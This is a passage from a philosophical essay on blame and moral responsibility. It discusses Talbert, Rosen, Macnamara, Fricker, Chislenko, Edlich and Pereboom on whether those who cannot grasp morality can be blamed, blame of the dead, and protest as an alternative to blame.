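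This seems right about pain, which everyone understands from their own case. It is harder to accept if the aliens say that bending a blade of grass wrongs it, and a man understands their explanation but finds it wholly unconvincing. He now knows what his steps do to the grass and walks on it anyway. Talbert's view implies that if the aliens are right, they may resent him. That sounds harsh, though perhaps only because it is hard to believe the aliens are right.

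Smith (2012) also replied to Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability for violating an obligation to someone. She holds that blame always contains at least an implicit demand that the wrongdoer justify herself. Talbert can agree that there is no need for a separate kind of responsibility with its own conditions, but his account of blame doesn't require the demand. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) argued that the competences Shoemaker requires for his different kinds of responsibility are less well motivated than Shoemaker supposes.

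### People who don't know that they are doing wrong

Psychopaths are rare, but many ordinary people do wrong while sincerely believing that they aren't. The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks it would be hard to justify blaming most of them. In his view, ignorance excuses a person unless it is his own fault, and it is his fault only if he knowingly mismanaged his opinions at some point. All blame must therefore trace back to an occasion when the person knowingly did wrong. Others can rarely be confident that there was such an occasion, so they can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

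One of Rosen's examples is Bill, who tells his wife a self-serving lie. Bill knows the lie is morally wrong, but through no fault of his own, his moral education has left him believing that moral considerations are not always decisive and that his own interests matter more here. Rosen thinks Bill's wife should say "Poor Bill" and conclude that he isn't to blame.

William FitzPatrick disputes this conclusion with the example of Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to ruin George and exploit the town. FitzPatrick grants that Potter may think this permissible, but argues that he had every opportunity to learn better and that it was reasonable to expect him to take it. Levy replies that someone as arrogant and incurious as Potter sees no reason to re-examine his values, so reasoning from what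 he already cared about could not have led him to do so.

Talbert thinks Levy is right about this. It doesn't help to say that Potter shaped his own character through earlier choices, because milder versions of the same vices presumably led him to make those choices. But Talbert rejects an assumption that Rosen, FitzPatrick and Levy all share, that people who don't know they are doing wrong are blameworthy only if they are to blame for not knowing. Potter knew that keeping the money would injure George, and he saw this as a reason to keep it. His action expresses the judgment that George's welfare is unimportant, whether or not he could have come to think otherwise.

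Bill's wife has similarly found out how much her interests matter to her husband. She doesn't need to look into his upbringing before protesting that they should matter more. She may also feel sorry for him, as Rosen suggests, and still protest.

Talbert treats ignorance of fact differently. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug, believing it is the best one, may have all the concern for her patient that anyone could ask. Talbert observes that some parents who forget a child in a hot car also seem to have been as concerned for their children as morality requires. If a person doesn't know how she is affecting others, her conduct may reveal little about how much they matter to her. But Potter knows how he is affecting others, and his ignorance consists partly in the judgment George objects to.

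### What Talbert still requires

On Talbert's account, then, blame responds to conduct that expresses an objectionable judgment about reasons. The wrongdoer must be able to weigh reasons and act on the result, must usually know what he is doing to other people, and must give their interests less weight than they deserve. He need not know, or be capable of knowing, that he is doing wrong.

These conditions exclude some potential targets. If a wild animal had injured George, Talbert would not attribute to it the judgment that George's injuries don't matter. He allows that animals may be sensitive to reasons in some way, but he thinks that evaluative judgments don't inform their behaviour richly or generally enough. The same condition would apply to machines. A person acting under a compulsion may also escape blame if she doesn't control her behaviour in a way that lets it express her judgments.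 Someone who uses justified force against an attacker decides to overlook the attacker's objections, but she is right to do so.

A person can merit resentment without causing actual harm. In *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, Talbert (2024) says that resentment is merited by a "moral affront", which is roughly a failure to show others the moral regard they are due. He discusses a man who sees a drowning child, thinks he could easily save the child, and decides not to. Unknown to the man, sharks in the water would have stopped him. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks the sharks relieve him of some responsibility. Talbert thinks he is just as blameworthy with the sharks there, because they don't change his attitude to the child. By the same reasoning, the driver would be just as blameworthy if the pedestrian had jumped clear, although fewer people would blame him.

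Some of what Talbert writes suggests that blame may be too easy in another way. He says the reasons that matter most for blame are "our reasons", meaning those that the victim and her sympathisers recognise. If their recognition were enough, any group with strong enough convictions could make its resentment fitting, and an attacker could fittingly resent the person who fought him off. Talbert's treatment of plants suggests a better reading. He says people who uproot plants aren't blameworthy, because they are right to judge that plants have no standing to object. On this reading, George's resentment is fitting because his welfare matters, and not just because he thinks it does.

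Talbert is less careful about this when he discusses Robert E. Lee, who led Confederate troops in the American Civil War. Lee's admirers say he acted out of loyalty to Virginia. Talbert suspects that people accept this as an excuse only because they feel the pull of loyalty themselves, and that they would be unmoved if Lee had acted solely out of racial hatred. This may well explain how people react to Lee, but how much blame he deserves should depend on how bad his judgments were, not on how foreign they seem to the person judging him.

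### Whether it is fair

Levy objects that nobody should blame people for what they had no fair opportunity to avoid. Potter could have returned the money only through a glitch in his reasoning, since nothing he cared about gave him a reason to. Talbert answers that no glitch or compulsion made Potter keep the money either. Potter did what he wanted, for reasons he endorsed, and would have returned the money if he had seen a decisive reason to. He couldn't avoid doing wrong mainly in the sense that he was bound to find the wrong option attractive. Talbert doesn't see how this makes the act less deliberate or less dismissive of George.

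Bernard Williams thought that blame works like advice given after the event. On this view, telling Potter that he ought to have returned the money is pointless, because he could not have used the advice. Talbert replies that "ought" can also point to a moral fact, such as that George deserved better. George's insistence on this makes perfect sense as protest, even if it may be futile as advice.

Alfred Mele imagines a more extreme case, in which secret manipulation turns a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) argues that if Beth then maliciously injures someone, blaming her would be appropriate, because how she weighs her own desires against another person's safety shows her will toward that person, wherever those desires came from. Critics can reply that the ill will isn't really hers.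 Beth's victim may well feel more resentment toward the people who manipulated her, and Talbert's view allows for that. But it is hard to be comfortable with the idea that she deserves the same resentment as Manson himself.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on what blame does to its target. Rosen counts recrimination, resentment and contempt as sanctions, and we naturally ask whether someone had a fair chance to avoid a sanction. The camp prisoners' condemnation imposed nothing on their murderers, and if the pedestrian protests mainly to affirm her own standing, she may impose nothing on the driver either. The question of fairness is more pressing if she shouts at him in the street or persuades his friends to drop him. Talbert's account shows at most that he merits her resentment, and she would still need to consider whether to treat him in these ways.

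Talbert's best reply is that if George had to regard Potter's conduct as unobjectionable because Potter could not have known better, George would have to concede that his own welfare is not a source of reasons. Talbert is surely right that nobody may ask this of George. Likewise, the driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter knew that he might hurt the pedestrian and saw no reason in that to slow down, and she doesn't have to agree with him. But she could refuse to agree, and say so publicly, without resenting him. To show that resentment is also fitting, Talbert has to rely on his claim that it responds only to what the driver's conduct expressed, and not to whether he could have done better.

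## The communicative view that only those who can answer can be blamed

Defenders of the communicative view think Talbert overlooks that resentment is also a message to the driver. If they are right, resenting a man who could never answer may be a mistake, because it addresses him as if he could.

### The argument from communication

Gary Watson first proposed that resentment and the other negative reactive attitudes are forms of communication, and he later used the idea to explain why psychopaths are not morally responsible. Stephen Darwall in 2006 and David Shoemaker in 2007 also drew on it to argue that responsible agents need moral competence. Macnamara thinks that their arguments share one structure:

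1. Morally responsible agents are eligible targets of blame.
2. Blame is a form of address, and its addressee is the wrongdoer.
3. So an eligible target of blame must be an eligible addressee.
4. An eligible addressee must have the capacities needed to give uptake.
5. Uptake of blame is sincere acknowledgment of fault, which involves feeling guilt.
6. Feeling guilt takes moral competence.
7. So morally responsible agents must have moral competence.

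Someone can be an eligible target of blame without being blameworthy. Macnamara compares eligibility to meeting the minimum qualification for a job, which many people do without getting the job. The pedestrian did nothing wrong at the crossing, so nobody should blame her for the collision, but she is the kind of being whom people can blame.

Macnamara supports the fourth step with examples of other roles. A groom makes a promise and a teacher conveys information, so nobody can be a groom without being able to promise, or a teacher without being able to convey information. Likewise, an addressee gives uptake, so an addressee must be able to give it.

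Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what kind of address blame is. Watson and Darwall think it is a demand, so they emphasise the ability to recognise the blamer's authority. In 2007 Shoemaker thought it was also an invitation to feel what the victim feels, which takes empathy. (His later view is more complicated. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, he now discusses people who can show ill will but don't seem open to every response by which others hold them responsible.)

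In *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, Macnamara denies that blame is a demand. She imagines a graduate student who is working against a deadline and asks her roommate, who is going to campus anyway, to return some library books. The roommate refuses because she doesn't feel like it. She wasn't required to do the favour, so she has done nothing strictly wrong, but Macnamara thinks the student's resentment is apt. Macnamara still holds that resentment seeks a response. She can therefore agree with Talbert that some blame makes no demand and keep the argument from communication, which requires only that blame seeks acknowledgment.

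### Resentment as an unsent message

People often keep their resentment to themselves, and Scanlon objects that a private attitude isn't communication. Telling a wrongdoer off may be pointless if he can't appreciate what he hears, but Scanlon doesn't think this makes the blame itself inappropriate. Watson calls unspoken resentment "incipiently communicative". Macnamara thinks this phrase marks the problem more than it solves it.

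Her own solution distinguishes a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the owner's garage. On her account, a message represents something, and its function is to get a recipient to take up what it represents. The sign represents passers-by as staying off the lawn, and its function is to keep them off.

She uses "function" as biologists do when they say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. Hearts exist today partly because past hearts pumped blood. Something can have a function in this sense without anyone intending it, so resentment could have a function that the person feeling it has never thought about.

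Macnamara argues that one function of resentment is to evoke guilt. People tend to show their emotions on their faces, and a wrongdoer who sees that someone resents him sometimes feels guilty. His guilt matches the other person's resentment, because both represent him as having done wrong. Guilt leads people to apologise and make amends, which repairs relationships and helps hold the moral community together. Children who grow up in that community learn to care about moral values, and so they feel resentment when others flout them. So people feel resentment today partly because it evoked guilt in the past.

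The claim that resentment evokes guilt has the least evidence. Psychologists have found that fearful faces frighten other people and that signs of distress arouse sympathy. But Macnamara knows of no specific evidence that resentful faces evoke guilt, so she relies on everyday experience. Experiments have shown that angry faces evoke fear. Resentment might therefore have lasted partly because it frightened people into behaving better, and a person doesn't need moral competence to be frightened.

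This wouldn't refute Macnamara, since she allows that resentment may have several functions. But she thinks one of the most promising objections still open to her opponents is that blame seeks some response that doesn't require moral competence.

### A letter to the wrongdoer that others can read

Macnamara takes Talbert to mean that blame seeks a reply only when the blamer aims to get one. She objects that people don't decide to feel resentment in order to achieve something, because emotions aren't under their direct control. She adds that a person's aims don't change what a thing is for. A stapler used to prop a door open still has the function of fastening paper. Similarly, even if the pedestrian protests entirely for her own sake, her resentment still has the function of evoking guilt in the driver.

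Talbert can meet the objection about control, because the pedestrian can resent the judgment that the driver's conduct expressed without deciding to resent it. He needs to mention her aims only to explain why she speaks when she expects no reply, and people do decide whether to speak.

The stapler example is harder to answer, but it also raises a problem for Macnamara. Propping a door open with a stapler isn't a mistake if the door stays open. Similarly, even if the function of blame is to evoke guilt, people who blame someone who can't feel guilt aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they may be using blame for something else.

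Macnamara objects to Smith that the desire within an emotion doesn't depend on the circumstances. Fear makes people want to run even when a gorilla is charging and running is the worst thing they could do. She therefore doubts that blame includes a desire for the wrongdoer's acknowledgment when he is alive but only for other people's when he is dead. She thinks it more likely that both desires are always present and that people sometimes can't act on one of them.

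This objection assumes that blame is an emotion, which Smith denies. Smith could also say that the desire stays the same and only the people who can satisfy it change. Someone whose bicycle has been stolen wants it back. She might prefer the thief to return it himself, with an apology, but she doesn't acquire a new desire if the police return it instead. Perhaps the blamer likewise wants people to acknowledge the wrong, beginning with the person who did it.

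Macnamara agrees with Smith that blame also seeks a response from the community. She compares blame to an open letter, which the writer might address to a politician but also means the public to read. She thinks a second function of resentment is to get other people to join in condemning the wrong.

Once she has granted this, it is less clear why the wrongdoer must be able to answer. An open letter to a tyrant may be a good one even if he cannot read. Macnamara considers whether blame has a single complex function, which is to get acknowledgment from the wrongdoer or, failing that, from the community. She replies that we normally credit a thing that has two useful effects with two functions, as we do with a claw hammer, which drives nails in and pulls them out. But it is proper to use a claw hammer even when there are only nails to pull out. If blame has two functions, blaming someone who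 cannot feel guilt may still serve one of them.

Macnamara argues that this isn't enough. Almost everyone agrees that blaming someone is a way of holding them responsible, and she thinks that holding someone responsible is something one person does *to* another. In her view, it would be odd if the pedestrian could hold the driver responsible while communicating only with neighbours who have done nothing wrong.

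This is a problem for Smith, who made a similar complaint about Scanlon's account, but less of one for Talbert. Macnamara cites Watson, Darwall and McKenna for the view that holding someone responsible is an engagement between two people, but all three already treat blame as communicative. And if the driver dies that evening and an inquest finds him at fault, it seems natural to say that the inquest held him responsible, though it could not communicate with him.

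### Promising a carrot to a donkey

Talbert used the example of the camp prisoners, whose blame was apt even though their executioners were never going to repent. Macnamara agrees that their blame was apt but thinks Talbert confuses blame that fails with blame that is misdirected.

She explains the difference with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who catalogued the ways speech acts go wrong. If a man promises a donkey a carrot and doesn't intend to give it one, he is insincere. He has also tried to make a promise to a creature that can't be a party to one, which Austin called a misinvocation. It would still be a misinvocation even if he were sincere and gave the donkey the carrot.

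Macnamara thinks that blaming someone who lacks moral competence is a misinvocation too. The problem is that the blamer treats someone as an addressee who cannot be one, and the lack of acknowledgment is only a symptom of this. So Talbert can't refute the argument from communication by describing apt blame that got no answer, because the argument doesn't include the claim that unanswered blame is inapt.

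Watson draws a similar distinction between people who won't answer and people who can't. Occasionally a Nazi, a Mafioso or a white supremacist makes what Watson calls a "return" to morality. He says "return" because such a person already had some moral concern, perhaps for his own family, which he later revived or extended to others. Watson supposes that a psychopath has no such concern to return to.

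This is a good answer to Talbert's argument from the prisoners. The driver who doesn't care and the driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter might both shrug at the pedestrian, but it doesn't follow that she is in the same position with each. Talbert could still ask why it should matter that someone can be reached in principle if nobody will ever reach him. Macnamara answers that a person who performs a role badly still has the role, as a bad teacher is still a teacher. But she concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and that she doesn't yet have one.

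Without such a theory, a lot depends on whether blame is like a promise. A promise gives the other person a claim that he can insist on or waive, so it makes sense that he must be able to do both. A denunciation needs an audience and someone who has done what the speaker denounces, but it may not need the culprit to be capable of a reply. Protest theorists think that blame is more like a denunciation, and the donkey example doesn't show that they are wrong.

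### Blaming the dead

If the argument from communication is sound, blaming the dead is a misinvocation, because they can't answer. Macnamara accepts this conclusion. But people do blame the dead, as in Smith's example of the slaveholders, and usually without finding it odd.

Macnamara's reply has two parts. She first says the argument is mainly about who is a morally responsible agent, and that it gives the right answer about the dead, who are not agents of any kind. This is true, but it doesn't explain why blaming them seems fitting. She then says that blame looks backward as well as forward. It seeks uptake, which the dead can't give, but it also represents someone as having shown ill will, and a slaveholder did show ill will when he was alive. She suggests that people find it appropriate to blame him because they notice that this part of their blame is fitting.

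Accepting that blame of a dead man is partly appropriate, as a promise to a donkey is not, concedes a good deal to the protest theorists. It implies that what a wrongdoer expressed can make blame appropriate in one respect, whether or not he can respond. Talbert thinks this is the respect that matters.

Macnamara can still exclude the psychopath, because the slaveholder was once morally competent and the psychopath never was. But she would then be excluding the psychopath because he can't show the relevant kind of ill will, not because he can't answer. She classifies this as a separate argument from the argument from communication, and Talbert was answering it when he compared psychopaths with people who never use their moral capacities. Macnamara also warns against trusting intuitions about the dead, since people who can show ill will can normally also give uptake. If Talbert is right, though,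 psychopaths are another exception, because they can show ill will without being able to give uptake.

In *Blaming the dead*, Jefferson (2024) compares cases that support different sides. In David Lodge's novel *Thinks...*, Helen discovers that her late husband, Martin, was repeatedly unfaithful. She is furious, but all she can do is write in her diary. In June 2020, a crowd in Bristol pulled down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston and pushed it into the harbour.

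Martin is dead, but Helen still wants to tell him what he did to her and have him acknowledge it, as Macnamara would expect. Jefferson thinks her blame is fitting but tragic, because it cannot reach him. But Jefferson doubts that people who condemn Colston much mind that he will never feel guilty, since they want the living to recognise what he did. Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas say that blaming the dead is "mostly a signal for the living". Jefferson agrees, but stresses "mostly" because of cases like Helen's.

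McKenna treats all blame of the dead as derived from how people would respond to them if they were alive. He says he can blame Hitler because he can imagine calling him to account, but he can't blame Julius Caesar in the same way. This describes Helen very well, but it doesn't explain why people in Bristol were so angry with a man who had been dead for centuries.

Jefferson attributes this to the persistence of racism and the after-effects of the transatlantic slave trade. People condemn David Hume for his racist remarks but rarely get angry about Aristotle's defence of slavery, since nobody today suffers from the effects of slavery in ancient Greece. This fits well with Hieronymi's idea that people resent a past wrong when the claim it made is still a threat. It also counts against Macnamara's view that blamers always want the wrongdoer's acknowledgment. She could insist that the crowd in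 Bristol wanted Colston's acknowledgment too, but nothing they did suggests it.

But the protest theorists can't count all such cases as blame. In *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Jefferson says that Hume has become a symbol and that his personal culpability is not the point. If so, the people who condemn him don't meet Smith's definition of blame, which requires them to judge that he is blameworthy. They may be protesting against racism without blaming Hume. In her earlier article, Jefferson said that condemning Hume or Colston requires at least a judgment that he was at fault, and that people should make sure the facts support it. That seems right if the condemnation is to count as blame.

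### Fricker's paradigm

Communicative theorists don't have to treat blame of the dead as a misinvocation. In *What's the Point of Blame?*, Fricker starts from a basic case and explains other kinds of blame as derived from it. In the basic case, you come home from a weekend away to find that your neighbours haven't walked your dog, although they promised to take care of him. You tell them, with feeling, that they were at fault, and the point is to bring them to feel remorse.

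This can work even if the neighbours didn't see that they had a reason to walk the dog. Fricker takes from Bernard Williams the idea that if you treat people as if they already recognised a reason, they may come to recognise it because they want your respect. So the pedestrian may have some hope of getting even a driver who doesn't care to recognise his reason, if he minds what she thinks of him.

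Fricker then considers two friends who hear on the news that French lorry drivers are likely to strike. One blames the union leaders and the other blames the management. Neither friend is upset, and neither is talking to anyone in France. But Fricker thinks the example keeps some features of the basic case. The friend who blames the management is making an accusation on the drivers' behalf, one he thinks they could make themselves. He is also trying to bring the other friend's moral understanding closer to his own. Silent blame is a message someone has decided to withhold, as people sometimes withhold a warning.

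Fricker doesn't discuss the dead, but her explanation extends to them easily. The people who pulled down Colston's statue were accusing him on behalf of those he enslaved and trying to change how others in Bristol thought of him.

If this is the right way to think about blame, the argument from communication has a problem. Its second premise is that blame is always addressed to the wrongdoer, but on Fricker's account this is true only of the basic case. Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, also treats blame addressed to the wrongdoer with a view to repair as a paradigm, and he doesn't claim that it is the only kind. If a person must have a certain ability to be blamed in the paradigm case, it doesn't follow that every target of blame must have it.

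Wallace does use the paradigm as a standard, calling blame pathological when it has features that prevent it from becoming part of a conversation about repair. One example is a boss who rages at his staff over a problem he caused himself. The pedestrian, by contrast, has a genuine grievance and might welcome a conversation with the driver. If he has never been able to grasp why other people matter, his incapacity, rather than any feature of her blame, prevents that conversation.

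Fricker (2025) has since revised her account in *Minimalist Blame*. She used to think that an accusation needed some feeling behind it to get the wrongdoer's attention, but she now thinks that the force of the accusation is enough. A cookery teacher who tells a student that she puts too much salt in her sauces may only be helping her. If he says it in an accusing way, however calmly, he is blaming her. On this view, blame is a judgment that finds fault with someone, made from an accusatory stance.

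Fricker argues that this is a better definition than one in terms of protest, because people protest a deed, such as a cruel joke, but blame the person who told it. Smith can reply that she doesn't say blame and protest have the same object. On her definition, the pedestrian changes her attitude to the driver as a way of protesting the claim implicit in his conduct. Similarly, shoppers boycott a store to protest the wages it pays.

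Fricker also suggests that silent blame may be "largely a waste of energy" if its target never senses it. That may be true, but it concerns whether blame is useful, not whether it is fitting.

Her objection to silent protest, which Brink and Nelkin share, is more serious. Eugene Chislenko had defended the idea with Macnamara's example of an email, which is still an email if nobody sends it. Fricker accepts this about emails, but she thinks that a protest, like a declaration of loyalty, has to be expressed. If a friend arranges to meet you at a demonstration but then messages to say she will be protesting inwardly at home, she isn't protesting.

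Fricker seems to be right about what "protest" means. Protest theorists could reply that what matters is the pedestrian's refusal to accept that the driver was entitled to treat her as he did, which she can keep to herself. Hieronymi and Talbert could accept this without giving up much of what they say about when resentment is fitting. But a silent refusal might lead to a protest without yet being one. This is close to Wallace's claim that blame disposes people to protest. Protest theorists are left with a plausible account of what people do when they express blame, but not a definition that covers unexpressed blame.

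## Protest without blame

If protest is only one of the things that blame leads people to do, people might blame without protesting and protest without blaming. In *Blame and Protest* (2019), Eugene Chislenko argued that they do both. He accepts that protest can be silent, which he defended with the example of the unsent email, but he objects that the protest account misdescribes blame.

### Contempt, silence and a wider sense of "protest"

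One of his counterexamples is contempt. Suppose the pedestrian blames the driver but comes to think so little of him that she would find it beneath her to object to what he does or argue with him about how he may treat people. His other counterexample is unexpressed blame. Even if silent protest is possible, a man who has blamed his brother for thirty years, but long ago stopped arguing with him even in his head, doesn't seem to be protesting.

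Hieronymi can set contempt aside because her thesis covers only resentment, but Smith can't, because she defines all moral blame as protest. Her best reply is that she uses "protest" broadly enough to cover both the pedestrian's blame and the man's. The pedestrian looks down on the driver because she refuses to let what he did pass as acceptable, and the man still hasn't accepted what his brother did.

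Chislenko thinks this reply makes the category too broad to capture what is distinctive about blame. Someone who forgives without condoning, as Hieronymi describes it, has stopped blaming but still refuses to accept that anyone may treat her that way. *Blame as Attention* extends this objection to theories that define blame by its function. Such theories easily cover too much, since other reactions may serve the same function as well as blame does, or better. It is also hard to say which function is central. Someone who shouts "God damn it, you left your shoes out again!" may be enforcing a rule, expressing herself, trying to dominate the other person and withdrawing from him, all at once.

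Smith could reply that the forgiver doesn't meet her definition, because the forgiver has given up her changed attitude to the wrongdoer. That is right, but the broad sense of "protest" still causes a problem with the criminal's mother. In Smith's account the mother feels only sorrow, yet she surely refuses to accept what her son did, and she has changed her plans. If that is enough for protest, she blames him. Smith could say that the mother didn't change her plans as a way of refusing anything, but the same seems true of the man who no longer argues with his brother even in his head. Smith has to use "protest" broadly to count him as blaming his brother, and narrowly to avoid counting the mother as blaming her son.

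### Gandhi and King

Chislenko's case for protest without blame rests on the tradition of nonviolent resistance that includes Mohandas Gandhi's campaigns against British rule in India and Martin Luther King Jr.'s campaigns against racial segregation in the United States. Chislenko thinks that people in this tradition characteristically protest without blaming. In 1987, Watson had similarly described Gandhi and King as confronting their oppressors without malice.

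Defenders of the protest account can say that they never claimed all protest is blame. This reply works for someone who says only that blame is one kind of protest. But Smith also says which kind, and some nonviolent protesters seem to fit her description. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, led by King, began boycotting the city's segregated buses. Suppose one of them judges that the people who run the buses have attitudes that impair their relations with her. She walks to work to protest what segregation implies about her, and she wants them to acknowledge that it is wrong. She meets every condition in Smith's definition, so if she blames no one, the definition is too broad.

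Smith's best reply is that the boycotter does blame them, but without hating them. Smith's account requires no particular emotion, so it allows for calm blame. There was also plenty of blame in these movements. At the funeral of James Chaney, one of three activists murdered in Mississippi in 1964, the civil rights organiser Dave Dennis said he blamed those who stood by just as much as the killers. Some advocates of nonviolence treat blame as part of the method. *Must we change our hearts before throwing off our chains?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012) quotes Van Hook as saying that people who practise nonviolence purely as a strategy cast most of the blame on their opponents to win public sympathy.

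Chislenko says only that nonviolent resistance characteristically does without blame, so a few angry speeches don't refute him. The harder question is whether King himself blamed anyone. In 1963 he wrote from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that he was gravely disappointed with white moderates. Schönherr (2022), in *Blameless Moral Criticism*, argues that moral disappointment holds people responsible without blaming them. His example is Jonas, an admired urban gardener who could help to make a minority's neglected food more popular by planting yuca, but plants cauliflower because he slightly prefers the taste. Schönherr thinks we should be disappointed in Jonas, but that blaming him would be too harsh. But Schönherr reserves disappointment without anger for conduct that is bad but not wrong, and King thought the moderates' failure was much more serious. Schönherr also notes that McKenna might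 count disappointment as blame if it communicates something to its target, as King's letter did.

Chislenko's later account makes his example harder to defend. In *Blame as Attention*, he proposes that to blame something is to attend to it as a source of badness, without necessarily being angry or even believing that someone is blameworthy. But nobody can protest against segregation without attending to it as a source of badness, so on this account King was blaming something or someone whenever he protested. Chislenko could say that this wasn't *moral* blame, which is a narrower category. That would save the example, but the disagreement with Smith would then depend on a definition of moral blame that he doesn't give.

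Even so, his practical conclusion, that people should often aim to replace blame with protest, still seems to hold. If blame were protest, this advice would make no sense, yet people have understood it and tried to live by it. They evidently see a difference between standing up to someone and holding the wrong against him, even if philosophers can't agree on where the second begins. The difference matters because protest has a better reputation than blame. Chislenko, in *The Whitewashing of Blame*, complains that some of blame's defenders play down its morally problematic features, for example by inferring that blame is good because it has one useful function. Even if protest is valuable, the grudges and reproaches that often come with it may not be.

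### Objecting to conduct

If people can protest without blaming, they must be doing something other than holding the wrong against the wrongdoer. In *The Scope of Moral Protest*, Edlich (2025) describes protest as a way of taking a stance, in which a person commits herself to treating what she protests against as morally objectionable. If the pedestrian says that nobody may drive at people like that, she can't consistently be indifferent when her brother does the same thing. She can make this commitment without the driver's agreement.

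Taking a stance goes beyond judging, because a person who protests against an injury commits to continuing to oppose such treatment. Edlich also connects protest with its own class of moral emotions. So a person can protest with feeling but without blame, and the presence of feeling isn't enough to distinguish the pedestrian's resentment from her protest.

On Edlich's account, protest is apt because the conduct is objectionable, and conduct can be objectionable even if the person isn't blameworthy. Bill's wife can agree with Rosen that her husband isn't to blame and still object to the lie. The distinction also helps with the driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter. His reasons for driving on were terrible, and the pedestrian can say so even if no one has settled whether he could have had better ones.

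If the person's blameworthiness isn't what makes conduct objectionable, it is less obvious what does. Harm can't be enough, because hurricanes cause harm and people can't protest against them. Ill will can't be the answer either, because it would bring back the dispute about what psychopaths can express. Edlich first considers the idea that objectionable conduct breaches an obligation. This would explain why the lie is objectionable, but Jonas had no obligation to plant yuca, and his choice still seems open to some complaint. Edlich then considers two other explanations, that conduct is objectionable because of its content or because it is open to criticism. The second is promising because people often criticise what someone did while accepting that he couldn't have done better. For example, a chess player's move may be a blunder even if nobody of his strength would have seen the refutation.

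Ignorance of fact is a difficult case for any such view. Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a laboratory sent her another patient's results. Her patient has suffered something that should not have happened, and he may protest to the hospital. But it would be odd for him to protest against the doctor's reasoning, which was faultless. If he can still object to her conduct, "objectionable" may mean little more than "bad for him in a way that someone caused". It seems better to say that he has a complaint against the laboratory and that the doctor did nothing he could object to, although she might still owe him an explanation.

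Edlich uses objectionability to criticise attributionism, the view held by Talbert, Smith and Scanlon that blame requires only that the conduct reflect the agent's own judgments. Attributionism appeals partly because it lets us take seriously what a psychopath or an incorrigible bigot does to people. Edlich answers that we can also do this by protesting. He thinks we have reason not to insist on a broad notion of blameworthiness, because some of our moral responses to conduct don't depend on whether anyone is responsible for it.

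### What victims need

Talbert objects that accounts like this fail victims. If George Bailey may not blame Mr. Potter, Bailey seems to lose his grounds for complaint. People often exempt wrongdoers out of fairness to them, but this burdens the victim, who has already been wronged and now has to treat her anger as a mistake.

Edlich replies that victims can get what they need by objecting and demanding redress. By objecting, George denies that Potter was entitled to do what he did, so George doesn't have to concede that his own welfare is no source of reasons. By demanding redress, he insists that Potter put things right. Redress doesn't always depend on fault. If a borrowed umbrella is stolen, the borrower normally owes the lender a new one, even if he took good care of it.

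Redress of this sort would not satisfy the pedestrian, who wants the driver to acknowledge his fault. But if he can acknowledge it, Edlich's account also leaves her free to blame him. If he can't, blaming him won't change that, and she loses only her resentment by giving up blame. She might reasonably mind losing it. People who have been told for years to calm down may hear "you may object, but you may not resent him" as another instruction of that kind.

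But her need for resentment can't show that resentment is fitting. Suppose someone secretly drugs a man's drink, and the man, no longer knowing what he is saying, humiliates a stranger in front of her friends. The stranger has just as much need to hear that she didn't deserve it as she would if he had been sober. If victims' needs made blame fitting, it would be fitting for her to blame him, and almost nobody thinks it is. Talbert would say that the insults didn't express the man's own judgment of her, whereas Potter's conduct expressed his judgment of George. That is a good answer, but it appeals to what Potter's conduct expressed, not to what George needs, so the victim objection adds nothing to the argument Talbert already had.

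The needs of victims may even count in favour of protest. In *The Victim's Perspective*, Leventi (2025) complains that philosophers' examples are too abstract to show what victims go through, since being insulted once on the way to work is very different from being insulted every day at school. She recommends moral protest as an alternative to blame for people who suffer repeated harm in a relationship they cannot leave. Her recommendation is understandable, because a victim who has to go home to the man who harms her cannot use many ordinary ways of blaming him, such as withdrawing trust or keeping away. She may still be able to believe that he has no right to do this, and to tell a friend. Telling the man himself may be dangerous, so protest is not always easier than blame, but she has more ways to do it.

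### Protest without anger or desert

Derk Pereboom recommends protest for a different reason. He is a sceptic about free will and denies that anyone has the control over their actions that "basic desert" requires. Someone who deserves pain in this basic sense deserves it just because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not his suffering would do any good. Pereboom thinks moral anger typically presupposes that wrongdoers deserve pain in this way, and he concludes that people should learn to do without such anger.

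He once suggested that sadness could serve some of the purposes of resentment, as *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* notes. In his 2021 book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, he proposes a more assertive alternative, a "stance of moral protest", again with Gandhi and King as examples. Someone who takes this stance opposes a person for having acted wrongly and is disposed to confront him. She aims to improve him, to repair their relationship, to protect people from further wrongs or to restore the integrity of those he has wronged. If the driver responds well, he will feel regret, which is painful but doesn't involve thinking that he deserves the pain.

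Pereboom introduces this stance in the chapter *The Stance of Moral Protest*, where he says that to blame is to take it. Chislenko would say that someone who takes it has replaced blame with protest. They can agree about what that person should do and differ only about whether "blame" is a good name for it. Pereboom disagrees more deeply with Talbert. Talbert thinks the camp prisoners had good reason to condemn their murderers even if nothing would come of it, but Pereboom's stance has to aim at some future good. If the driver is beyond improvement, the pedestrian can still take the stance to protect other people or for her own sake, so long as it might help.

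Hieronymi criticised this proposal in her review of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She describes a man whose self-esteem depends on not having to compete with women as equals. When his department promotes women at the same rate as men, he complains about falling standards. She is sure he can't help seeing things this way, but she resents it anyway. In her view, his inability makes him no less disrespectful, just as a person's inability to be reliable gives nobody a reason to rely on him. So she denies that her anger assumes he could have avoided what he did. Anger also doesn't always seem to involve a belief that someone deserves pain. People get angry with a friend who turns up a few minutes late without thinking she ought to suffer for it.

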